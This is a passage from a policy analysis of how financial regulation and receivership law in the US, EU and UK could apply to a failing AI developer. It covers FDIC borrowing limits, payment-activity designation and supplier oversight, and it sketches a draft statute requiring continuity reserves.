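The money comes from the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which is empty until the FDIC borrows from the Treasury. Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC can then make the money available to the receivership, for example by lending to the bridge company or guaranteeing its debts. The FDIC describes the fund as a backstop and would look for private loans first.

Congress set two limits on the borrowing:

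- **First 30 days.** The FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the company's total assets, as shown in its latest accounts.
- **After that.** The limit becomes 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available to repay the loan. The FDIC can switch to this limit sooner if it finishes the valuation early.

Before it borrows under the second limit, the FDIC must also agree a repayment plan with the Treasury.

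Suppose the hypothetical developer runs out of money at the end of June 2030. It has swapped its Treasury bills for chips and other equipment, but its latest accounts still show $100 billion of assets, so the first limit is $10 billion. The FDIC pauses new training and gives up whatever computing it can cancel freely, which cuts the computing bill from $6 billion a month to $4 billion. Staff and other costs are $1 billion a month, and the remaining customers pay $3 billion. The bridge company therefore needs to borrow $2 billion a month, which is well within the first limit.

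The first limit would be ample only because this developer bought equipment. If it had rented computing instead and its accounts showed $25 billion of assets, the limit would be $2.5 billion. That would not cover one month's computing if customers delayed their payments until they knew what was happening. The model weights would not raise the limit, since accounting rules mostly leave them off the balance sheet.

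They do count towards the second limit, which uses fair value. Suppose valuers decide that everything the developer owns would sell for $40 billion. The second limit is then $36 billion, enough for 18 months at $2 billion a month. But chips age and models fall behind. If the assets lose $2 billion of value each month, the limit falls while the debt grows:

| Months after takeover | Fair value ($ billion) | Limit at 90 percent | Borrowed so far | Left for other creditors |
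|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 34 | 30.6 | 6 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 25.2 | 12 | 16 |
| 9 | 22 | 19.8 | 18 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 20 (over the limit) | 0 |

Creditors could have shared $40 billion at the start. By the ninth month only $4 billion is left, and the money runs out in the tenth, about when the FDIC would hope to finish. Creditors would have done much better if the FDIC had accepted a hurried buyer's offer of just $25 billion in the first week.

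The FDIC could slow the borrowing by repudiating more computing contracts. If that cut the bill to $2 billion a month, the bridge company would break even and need no loan. However, a buyer might want the developer partly for its computing capacity, which the FDIC would have given up.

The valuation could be badly wrong. Nobody has sold a leading developer's weights in a receivership, and one strong release by a rival could halve their price. Under a 2012 rule, the calculation also leaves out assets that a law or regulation prevents the company from selling. If a security order barred the company from selling the weights to anyone, its most valuable asset might not count.

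### Should banks pay for an AI failure?

If the FDIC borrows $18 billion and the business sells for $14 billion, the receivership is $4 billion short. The law bars the FDIC from passing this loss to taxpayers. The FDIC first recovers money from creditors who received more than they would have in a liquidation, except for payments that kept essential operations going. It then charges a levy on financial companies with at least $50 billion of assets, and on any other company the Federal Reserve supervises after designation. It normally has five years to collect.

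Google, Amazon and the chipmakers would pay nothing, even though they had earned billions from the failed developer. A rival AI developer that took its customers would also pay nothing, unless the Council had designated the rival too. A bank would have to pay even if it had never lent to an AI company.

The FDIC set a precedent of sorts after the bank failures of 2023, when it charged roughly 110 banking groups, mostly to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at two banks. It first estimated the total charge at about $16 billion. The depositors were largely technology companies and their investors, but the banks that paid had at least benefited from the end of a run on banks.

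That is also the best argument for charging them here. If a receivership prevents a run on the funds that lent to data centers, large lenders benefit, and the FDIC must consider how much each company benefited when it sets the levy. This argument hardly applies to lenders without large AI exposures. The large US banking groups could afford $4 billion, which is only about 0.02 percent of their assets. But it is hard to see why they should insure an industry that pays them no premium, and the arrangement would give cloud companies little reason to care how recklessly a developer signed contracts with them.

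### What officials did in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $200 billion of assets, and insurance covered less than a tenth of its deposits. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Regulators closed it on Friday. By Sunday the government had promised to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, and the Federal Reserve had announced one-year emergency loans for other banks. SVB's failure alone cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

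*Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026, Iowa Law Review) examines why officials set aside the tools they had spent more than a decade preparing. Officials received 914 living wills from 163 institutions between 2012 and 2023. Zhang gives two explanations. First, living wills and Title II deal with one company at a time, while a panic across many companies needs a response that covers them all, such as deposit insurance. Second, officials in a panic cannot tell which kind of problem they have, and rich and well-connected people are demanding a rescue, so officials choose a response that has worked before over one nobody has tried.

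SVB is an imperfect example for Zhang's argument. He writes that the FDIC could have used Title II on SVB, but also explains that Title II excludes insured banks. The FDIC could have used Title II only on SVB's parent company, which filed for chapter 11 a week after the bank failed. SVB's living will was also a plan for an ordinary FDIC receivership, with a sale of the whole bank as one option. The FDIC did set up a bridge bank and sell most of the business, but officials abandoned the principle that uninsured creditors take losses.

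Credit Suisse is much better evidence. The Swiss regulator had described the bank's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement" about a year before it collapsed. The plan was a single point of entry resolution, and an international review later found that the authorities could have carried it out. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS, the other giant Swiss bank. The central bank provided $108 billion of liquidity support, and the government offered about $10 billion of insurance against losses. The authorities wiped out $17 billion of bonds while letting shareholders keep something, denied shareholders a vote, and waived competition law.

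They worried about how markets would react to losses for bondholders, whether customers would trust a restructured bank, and whether the mechanics would work. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, FDIC chairman Hill (2025) also describes a serious legal gap in the plan, which regulators had approved. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission thought that turning Credit Suisse's bonds into shares would have raised difficulties under US securities law.

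Both of Zhang's explanations count against using Title II on an AI developer. Officials could most easily justify a receivership in a slump, which by his account is when a tool for single companies works worst. Taking over one developer would not persuade investors that the others would ever earn enough to pay for their data centers. Officials would also be using the power for the first time, on an unfamiliar kind of company, and a takeover by a large cloud company would be a tempting alternative.

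His claim that the tool can work for an isolated failure has weaker support. He cites the rescues of the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, when the FDIC protected all depositors and creditors, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, when 14 firms put in $3.6 billion and the fund kept paying its debts. These cases suggest that quick action on one company can prevent a panic, but they offer little evidence about whether officials can impose losses on creditors without starting one.

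Zhang proposes that officials practice on smaller companies. He would lower the size at which the resolution rules apply from $250 billion of assets to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Practice seems to help. The Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs in the 2008 crisis and two months to set up 13 in 2020. But the $250 billion threshold governs living wills. Title II has no minimum size, but it requires the Treasury Secretary to find that a failure would seriously harm financial stability, which would rarely be true of a $25 billion company. Congress would also have to relax that requirement. The idea hardly works for AI developers, because there are too few of them to practice on.

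### The case for keeping the power, and the FDIC's new plans

Lawyers and regulators have defended Title II, though it has not been used. Lee (2016) opposed repeal in *The Case Against Repealing Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act*, written when Republicans were about to control both Congress and the White House. Lee called Title II a singular development in US law. The House voted to repeal it the following year, but the Senate did not. In 2018 President Trump's Treasury reviewed the power and recommended keeping it for emergencies and adding a new kind of bankruptcy for financial companies.

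Lack of use is weak evidence against an emergency power, since no US financial company on the scale of Lehman has failed since 2010. It is more important to ask whether bankruptcy could do the same job. Bankruptcy has no equivalent of the Treasury credit line, which would matter most in a slump. Martin Gruenberg, Hill's predecessor at the FDIC, acknowledged in a speech that until the agency has successfully wound down a giant US bank, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

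Under Hill, the FDIC has become less enthusiastic about bridge banks. He compares them to a melting ice cube because they keep losing customers and value after the takeover. They were also expensive to finance in 2023, when the receiverships took on $273 billion of borrowing from the Federal Reserve, needed nearly nine months to repay it, and paid about $1 billion in penalty interest alone. Hill now wants the FDIC to aim for a sale over the first weekend and run a bridge bank only if it cannot find a buyer.

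The agency has changed several of its rules and plans to match:

- In April 2025 it stopped requiring large banks to build their plans around a bridge bank. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, reports that it intends to make the waivers permanent.
- In March 2026 its staff proposed dropping a 2009 policy on who may buy failed banks, according to Billingsley (2026), in *Rescission of Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*.
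- In May, Hill, in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, said that the FDIC also expected to discuss changes to living wills with the Federal Reserve.
- A later proposal would give large banks a small discount on their insurance premiums if they pass a test of how well they can fill an online data room for bidders, as Sullivan & Cromwell explain.

These changes concern banks and leave the Title II powers as they were. But the reasoning applies more strongly to an AI developer, whose customers and engineers can leave as easily as depositors. A weekend sale would need a buyer that already knew the business, and the FDIC could not prepare for the sale in the usual way. Although it can show bidders a bank's loan files, it could hardly put a leading model's weights in a data room, because a bidder who copied them would no longer need to buy the company.

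## Reaching an AI developer as a supplier to banks and payment systems

Some laws let a regulator control a service that banks or payment systems depend on without controlling the rest of the company that provides it. None of them has an 85 percent test. The main US examples are Title VIII of Dodd-Frank and the Bank Service Company Act, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have newer laws written for technology suppliers. An official who wants testing, inspections and incident reports would find these laws much easier to use on an AI developer than designation under Title I. But none of them provides a receivership, and only Title VIII clearly allows capital rules.

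### Payment activities under Title VIII

Title VIII lets the Council designate financial market utilities, which are systems that institutions use to pay one another or settle trades. The Council designated eight in July 2012, and all eight were still designated in February 2024, according to *Potential FSOC Scrutiny of “Big Tech” Firms* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Cravath. The Council can also designate a "payment, clearing or settlement activity", whichever companies carry it out, but had never done so as of the briefing.

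The activity must be one that "financial institutions" carry out. Banks and brokers qualify, and so does any other company "engaged in activities that are financial in nature" or incidental to finance. Acting as a finder is incidental to finance, so a developer whose assistant matches shoppers with sellers for a fee may already be a financial institution under Title VIII. A developer that processes loan data for banks may be one too. A developer could reply that it is not "engaged in" an activity that brings in a tiny share of its revenue, and no court has had reason to decide whether that is correct.

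Before designating an activity, the Council must consult other regulators and publish a notice. An institution that carries on the activity can then ask for a hearing to show that the proposal lacks "substantial evidence". Final designation requires the usual two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's.

The Federal Reserve then writes risk-management standards, which can include capital and collateral requirements, and examines the companies. Two market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, do this for companies they already oversee. The standards apply to every institution that carries out the activity, unless the regulators set a minimum size. If the Council designated payments by AI assistants, a developer's rivals would face the same rules. This would remove the main fairness objection to designating a single company.

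### Assistants that shop and assistants that move savings

In September 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat. The seller's payment company charged the card, while OpenAI passed on the payment details and took a fee from the seller. Title VIII's examples of payment activities include transmitting payment instructions, which fairly describes OpenAI's role. OpenAI could point out that the statute excludes "order entry" and other "pre-trade activity". Cravath describes that exclusion as covering common securities transactions, and the terms do come from trading, but the wording is not expressly limited to securities.

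The developer's better defense is that the activity must be "systemically important", meaning that it could cause serious liquidity or credit problems to spread among financial institutions or markets. Suppose one developer's assistants handled $200 billion of purchases a year, or about $550 million a day. CHIPS, a payment system for large banks whose operator the Council designated in 2012, moves close to $2 trillion a day. If the assistants stopped working, people would type in their own card numbers. The Council has not designated Visa or Mastercard, which handle far more purchases.

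An assistant that manages savings would be a more serious case. Suppose 20 million people each let the same assistant manage $5,000, for a total of $100 billion, and a tenth of that money is at one mid-sized bank. The assistant reads bad news about the bank and withdraws all $10 billion in a morning. If it then does the same at the next-weakest bank, a liquidity problem is spreading in the way Title VIII describes.

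But nothing has failed here, since the assistant did what its users wanted. The definition covers a situation in which "the failure of or a disruption to the functioning of" a utility "or the conduct of" a payment activity could cause trouble. "The conduct of" could stand by itself, in which case the assistant's normal behavior is enough, or it could belong with "disruption to", in which case the Council must show that an interruption would do the harm. One factor the Council must consider is the effect of a failure or disruption of the activity, which favors the narrower reading. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, since a run can start while every computer is working normally.

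If the broader reading is right, the Federal Reserve could limit how much money the assistants move in an hour, require a test before the developer puts a new model in charge of people's money, and require capital to cover mistaken payments. It would not gain authority over how the developer trains its models or over its computing contracts. Designating the activity would also not make the developer a financial company under Title II, so the FDIC could not take it over.

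Title VIII can also reach a developer that does no financial business. If an outside company performs a service integral to a designated utility, the utility's regulator can examine that service as though the utility performed it in-house. No AI developer is known to provide such a service, but one would if CHIPS came to depend on its model to decide which payments to hold back as suspicious.

### What happened to the technology companies

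The Council has considered technology companies' payment services before. In 2021 a group of senior US financial officials recommended that Congress pass a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. If Congress did not act, they wanted the Council to consider designating some stablecoin activities under Title VIII. Over the next two years, the debate widened to include payment apps and cloud companies.

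In December 2023 Rohit Chopra, who led the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and so had a vote on the Council, said that large technology firms were "creeping into the financial system". His examples were their payment networks, the cloud services that banks run on, and the foundation models behind new uses of AI. He said that the Council was "actively evaluating" its first designation of a payment activity. He did not name the activity, and the Council had designated none when he left office in February 2025.

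Officials and Congress used other laws for payment apps and stablecoins instead. In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under Chopra, adopted a rule to supervise payment apps that handle more than 50 million transactions a year, but Congress repealed it six months later. Congress passed a stablecoin law in July 2025. In August 2019, Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez had asked the Council to designate the three largest cloud companies as utilities under Title VIII, but it did not.

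These cases make a designation for AI payments look unlikely. Stablecoins were easier to designate, because their issuers' main business is moving money and a run on one is easy to imagine, yet the officials still wanted Congress to act first. The threat of designation may have given Congress some reason to act, but many stablecoin companies also wanted a law, so the threat's effect is hard to judge.

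### Recommendations and the AI Working Group

Under section 120 of Dodd-Frank, the Council can recommend that financial regulators set stricter standards for a risky activity. It must consult them and invite public comment. A regulator must then adopt the standards or similar ones, or explain within 90 days why it will not. The power can work even if the Council never issues final recommendations. The only time the Council used it, it proposed recommendations on money market funds in November 2012 but never finalized them, because the SEC wrote its own reforms, which it adopted in 2014.

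The procedure has changed with the Council's leadership. Dinwoodie (2024), a partner at Cravath, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie* that the 2019 guidance required a cost-benefit analysis for both recommendations and designations, and that the 2023 guidance dropped both requirements. He argued that the Council should generally work through existing regulators because the Federal Reserve lacks expertise in many industries outside banking, an argument that is at least as strong for AI.

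The Council could usefully recommend that bank regulators make every large bank list the tasks for which it relies on each AI developer's models, and show how long it could manage without them. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the European Central Bank similarly wants financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks with several providers. These measures would help banks keep operating even if the developer refused to cooperate. They would not keep a failing developer open, and the banks would bear most of the cost.

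The Council's AI Working Group would be the obvious body to prepare such a recommendation. The Council first listed the use of AI in finance as an emerging vulnerability in its 2023 annual report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the group two years later and asked it to explore how AI could make the financial system more resilient, as well as to watch for risks. The four roundtables that the Treasury described in July 2026 were part of an "AI Innovation Series", a name which suggests that officials are at least as interested in helping banks adopt AI as in limiting their dependence on it. The group has no powers of its own, but if it collected figures on which banks rely on which models, the Council would have evidence it now seems to lack.

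### Bank examiners and the Bank Service Company Act

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were starting to send their bookkeeping to outside computer centers. Under the Act, if a bank hires another company for certain services, federal bank regulators can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. They can do so without a Council vote and without showing a threat to financial stability. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

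The act covers "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions", along with some other banking services. A model that checks loan applications or sorts customers' complaints fits that description well. A coding assistant for the bank's programmers fits less clearly, and its developer could argue that it only supplies a tool while the bank's staff do the work. That argument gets weaker as developers sell agents that complete whole tasks.

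Federal Reserve examiners used their powers over bank suppliers to visit an Amazon data center in Virginia in April 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* later reported. An AI developer may also already have a duty to report computer incidents. Since May 2022, a company that performs services covered by the Bank Service Company Act has had to tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts those services, or is likely to disrupt them, for four hours or more. If the incident is serious enough, the bank then has 36 hours to tell its regulator.

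This looks like the most practical US power for an official worried about continuity, though it has gaps:

- **Resellers.** A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has its contract with Amazon. The act covers services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", so examiners could try to follow the work to Anthropic, but Anthropic might object that it serves Amazon, not the bank.
- **Other lenders.** Insurers and private credit funds are outside the act. The credit union regulator lost a similar power at the end of 2001, and the Council has asked Congress to restore it.
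- **Money.** An examiner would want to know whether the developer can pay its bills, since a supplier with no cash stops supplying. But the act concerns how the company performs a service, which is a poor basis for telling it how much capital to hold.

### The European and British lists

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities used those registers to identify the suppliers that the financial sector depends on most. They named 19 in November 2025.

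The UK started later and has designated fewer suppliers. The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026 and five more suppliers on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury, usually after a regulator's recommendation |
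| Main test | Systemic importance, role in essential financial activities, and lack of alternatives | Disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
| Named by early December 2026 | 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud businesses | Nine: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
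| Main duties | Give information, accept inspections, and respond to recommendations | Manage risks to critical services, test them, and report major incidents |
| Sanctions | Daily fines for obstruction; regulators can order financial firms to stop using the supplier | Directions, public criticism, and a ban on serving financial firms |
| Capital rules or receivership | Neither | Neither |

BlackRock's place on the British list shows how this approach differs from Title I. In 2014 the Council moved away from designating big asset managers as companies. The UK designated BlackRock as a supplier, and the company's response emphasized Aladdin, the investment software it provides to other institutions. British regulators oversee only the services the financial system depends on. Regulators could treat an AI developer the same way, supervising its service to banks but not its research.

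The European fines are modest for a large developer. The supervisor can fine a supplier up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, for at most six months. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of $68 billion a year, the maximum would be about $1.9 million a day, or roughly $340 million over six months. A supplier that ignores a recommendation isn't fined, but it has to explain why, and national regulators can eventually order banks to suspend or end their use of its service.

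UK regulators do not appear to have the power to fine these suppliers. Their harshest sanction, a ban on serving financial firms, would cause the interruption the law is meant to prevent, so they would hesitate to use it on a developer that many banks relied on. They could instead limit the ban to new contracts, which would be a more believable threat.

Neither system can easily control a US parent company. Risk managers questioned the EU's reach over US parents as soon as it published its list (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). Several companies on the list are European subsidiaries. A European supervisor can question a subsidiary in Dublin about an outage, but the engineers who changed the model and the executives who decide how much to spend on reliability may be in San Francisco.

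### When AI developers might join the lists

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) describes this a little more cautiously, as a signal that DORA "could eventually reach" these companies.

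Marc Andries, who directs the oversight work, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation, and a developer might do so in the hope that supervision would reassure cautious banks. Banks may well take designation as a sign of quality, although the British Treasury has tried to discourage this. It told a parliamentary committee, in a letter quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service.

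In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers. The government has so far named the cloud providers. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said in July only that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. Financial firms already depend considerably on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53 percent of "high-materiality" systems (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure does not show how many of those systems use the same developer's models, which matters more for designation. New British rules on reporting incidents and suppliers start on 18 March 2027 and should help to establish that number.

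A British designation would take up to about six months. The Treasury gives a supplier three months to respond and then has another three to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Council, by comparison, might need about 16 months under its proposed guidance. The evidence for a British designation is also easier to gather, because regulators have to show dependence on a service rather than forecast losses across the financial system.

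Until then, the cloud companies' designations may cover some AI models indirectly. A British bank that uses a model through Amazon or Microsoft gets it from a designated supplier, which has to manage risks in its own supply chain. A bank that buys the same model directly from the developer doesn't have this protection, so for now a bank's legal position seems to depend, oddly, on which company it buys from.

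Supervision produces useful information. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures reported in the first annual report under DORA (Walker 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In October 2025, a cloud outage hit many British financial firms at once (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). Regulators can learn from such events because the supplier recovers and is still there to answer questions, but a supplier that runs out of money may not recover.

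The British rules come closest to dealing with that case. A designated supplier must plan for its services ending for any reason, including how it would transfer them and return customers' data. For an AI developer, this plan would be a small living will covering its financial customers. But the hypothetical developer with a $4 billion monthly computing bill would need about $1.2 billion to serve those customers for three more months if they accounted for a tenth of its use. Neither the EU nor the UK requires a supplier to set that money aside, and neither has an official who could step in and spend it.

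## Drafting a statute for AI developers

Under existing US law, officials could in practice put a failing AI developer into receivership only if the Council had designated it while it held large amounts of Treasury bills. Without that designation, nobody can make it set aside money to keep serving its customers. Congress could fix both problems with a new statute, but most proposals so far address other issues.

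### What people have proposed

New Consensus wants to extend Title II directly to AI developers. Its proposed agency, FDIC-Tech, would take over a failed company and then permanently turn it into a public institution.

No bill to create a receivership for AI developers appears to have reached Congress. The other main proposals of 2026 deal with dangerous models rather than insolvency. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most capable models. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its own framework, with options for blocking models that fail testing. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

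The White House chose voluntary commitments. In September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits, and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse then, so anyone drafting a statute now is writing for the next Congress.

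A new statute should probably aim only to keep a failed developer's service running until its customers can move. Bankruptcy courts and financial regulators can deal with the lenders, since one developer's failure probably wouldn't severely damage the financial system. Controlling dangerous models needs a separate law, for reasons explained below.

### Which companies to cover

An AI developer stops meeting Dodd-Frank's 85 percent tests as it spends its Treasury bills, so the tests exclude it just as it runs short of cash. Size is a better test and easy to measure. The FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, puts that group at roughly five companies. The 36-month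 window also solves the timing problem, because a developer that has just run out of cash has nearly always spent heavily over the last three years.

An earlier version of the bill counted only revenue, so a lab with billions of dollars but no product would have had no obligations under it. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A receivership statute, however, should require revenue, because the failure of a lab without customers would not interrupt any service.

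Both plans also set a minimum amount of computing power used in training, which is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in the bill and 10²⁵ in Anthropic's framework. Developers can count operations fairly precisely, but any fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Oddly, officials could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, and the Canary Institute wants the reverse. The figure hardly matters for a receivership, since it describes how a company made its model and not who relies on it.

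A threshold based on capability, which Anthropic suggests adding over time, suits a law about control, because even a small bankrupt company could own a model that helps people make biological weapons, and somebody should check who buys it. But testers lack agreed methods for measuring some of these capabilities. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint, says agreed methods are missing even for cyber and biological capabilities. A company that failed such a test could therefore dispute the result in court on many grounds.

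Customers' dependence on a developer is the criterion most closely tied to the harm that a receivership would prevent. New Consensus would look for services essential to health care, energy, finance or government that customers could not readily replace. Dependence is hard to measure in advance. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, listed Claude among its AI tools on 30 January 2026. By 4 March it had removed Claude and added tools from xAI and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The list doesn't show whether the agency's work suffered from this apparently quick switch, and a hospital might need much longer to switch.

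The statute should probably use size to determine which companies have to prepare for failure, and dependence to determine whether a receivership opens when one of them fails. A size test would also cover Google, which is in no danger of failing but could help to pay.

### Who decides

Under Dodd-Frank, the Council designates companies one at a time, and the MetLife case showed how much it must document to defend each decision. If Congress puts the size thresholds in the statute, companies that meet them would be covered without being designated. A company could still dispute whether it meets the thresholds, but there would be no forecast of the effects of its failure to challenge.

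Fixed thresholds have their own risks. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the Federal Reserve's stricter rules automatically apply to a bank from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold with about $200 billion in assets, failed in 2023.

An agency still has to keep the list and check the companies' plans. OpenAI wants civilian oversight of frontier models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests them. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House gave the job of evaluating risks to the National Security Agency. Commerce is the better choice for continuity, because an intelligence agency should know a lot about protecting model weights but has little reason to know which hospitals could change suppliers.

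Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body like Finra, which polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal (2026) reports that industry money would pay for the body's experts and computing. This is a sensible way to fund good staff. But Finra oversees more than 3,000 firms, and a body with about five large members would be in an awkward position if one member was running out of money and the others hoped to hire its engineers.

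New Consensus proposes a Technology Stability Oversight Council. Its members would be the Treasury, the new receivership agency, and the federal agencies for competition, communications and cybersecurity. No member would be responsible for testing models, and the receivership agency would vote on which companies would be subject to its own authority.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Canary Institute points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and that the bill provides no money. A drafter should fix both. Even so, an office that Congress creates is likely to last longer than one that depends on a president. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. The Straits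 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump planned a 10-person AI safety board at the time of the accord, and that board could be dissolved just as easily.

Under a draft based on these choices, Commerce maintains the list, the FDIC acts as receiver, and both must agree before a receivership can open.

### What covered companies would have to do

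A drafter could drop most of the rules the Federal Reserve must set for a designated company, since bank-style capital rules are poorly suited to an AI developer. The liquidity rule and the living will are worth keeping in a narrower form.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want large developers to test for severe risks, publish how they manage them, report serious incidents and protect model weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules should cover the developer's activities as a whole, because some dangers, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems, do not depend on a particular model's properties. Such rules would also help in an insolvency, because a receiver would start with a recent account of how the company protects its weights. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes setting money aside for customers in its list of duties.

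The reserve could be small. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 percent of its revenue on computing to serve its customers, which at the third quarter's revenue would be about $2.5 billion a quarter. A reserve covering 90 days of computing for every customer would therefore take up about 2 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September. Including the staff needed to run the service might double the reserve, but Anthropic could still afford it.

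This works only if the developer can keep the computing that serves customers without paying for everything it ordered for research. Bankruptcy law generally makes a company keep or reject a contract as a whole. So the draft would require every large computing contract to include a clause letting a receiver, or managers in chapter 11, keep just the part that serves customers. Cloud companies would probably raise their prices in return, but they might still prefer the clause to having a customer reject the whole contract.

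The draft has three other duties:

- **Hold the reserve in trust.** Otherwise lenders could claim it as soon as the company failed.
- **File a continuity plan.** This is a living will about customers instead of creditors. It lists the customers who would need longest to switch, and the smallest team that could keep the service safe.
- **Keep code and technical documents with an outside custodian.** New Consensus suggests this, and it would help a new team take over if half the engineers left. The custodian should not hold the weights, because every extra copy is another one to steal.

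### When a receivership opens

The draft replaces Title II's finding about financial stability with one about customers. The FDIC and the Commerce Secretary could ask for a receivership if:

1. the developer has less than 90 days of cash at its current rate of loss, and no signed agreement for more
2. no private lender will finance a chapter 11 case on reasonable terms
3. customers who provide essential services could not move before the money and the reserve run out.

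The hypothetical developer losing $3 billion a month in 2030 would meet the cash condition at the start of April, with about $9 billion left. That is a month before officials would have an easily defended case under Title II. New Consensus would let officials act when a company is "failing or likely to fail", which is simpler but gives the company little idea of when officials could intervene.

If the trigger comes early, customers and staff may leave when they hear about it, and a developer that has nearly completed a funding round could lose it. The draft therefore counts signed agreements and also requires a finding that no lender is available.

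Officials should deal with dangerous models under a separate law rather than add them to the list of triggers, because the remedy for a dangerous model is to switch it off, while this receivership is meant to keep a service running. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. The bill excludes falls in share value from property damage, so officials could not use this power just because a developer's collapse would frighten investors.

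The two laws would overlap if a developer with a dangerous model went broke. An emergency order would bind the company's successors, so the bridge company and any later buyer would have to obey it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to the procedure. An FDIC receiver who paused a dangerous model without such an order might therefore be acting unlawfully. The draft needs to refer expressly to the emergency power and state what the receiver may do alone.

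Orders also need to be narrow enough for a receiver to work with. The June order was too broad for that, and it led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act allows orders that cover only some users or uses. With a list of approved hospitals and utilities, a receiver could keep serving them while everyone else lost access.

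### Who runs the company

The FDIC has closed more than 500 banks since 2008. It knows how to take over a company on a Friday, sort out claims and find a buyer, but it has never had to keep an AI model running. New Consensus would make FDIC-Tech either a separate agency or a specialized division of the FDIC. A separate agency could hire the right people, but it might wait ten years for its first case, and good engineers rarely stay without work to do.

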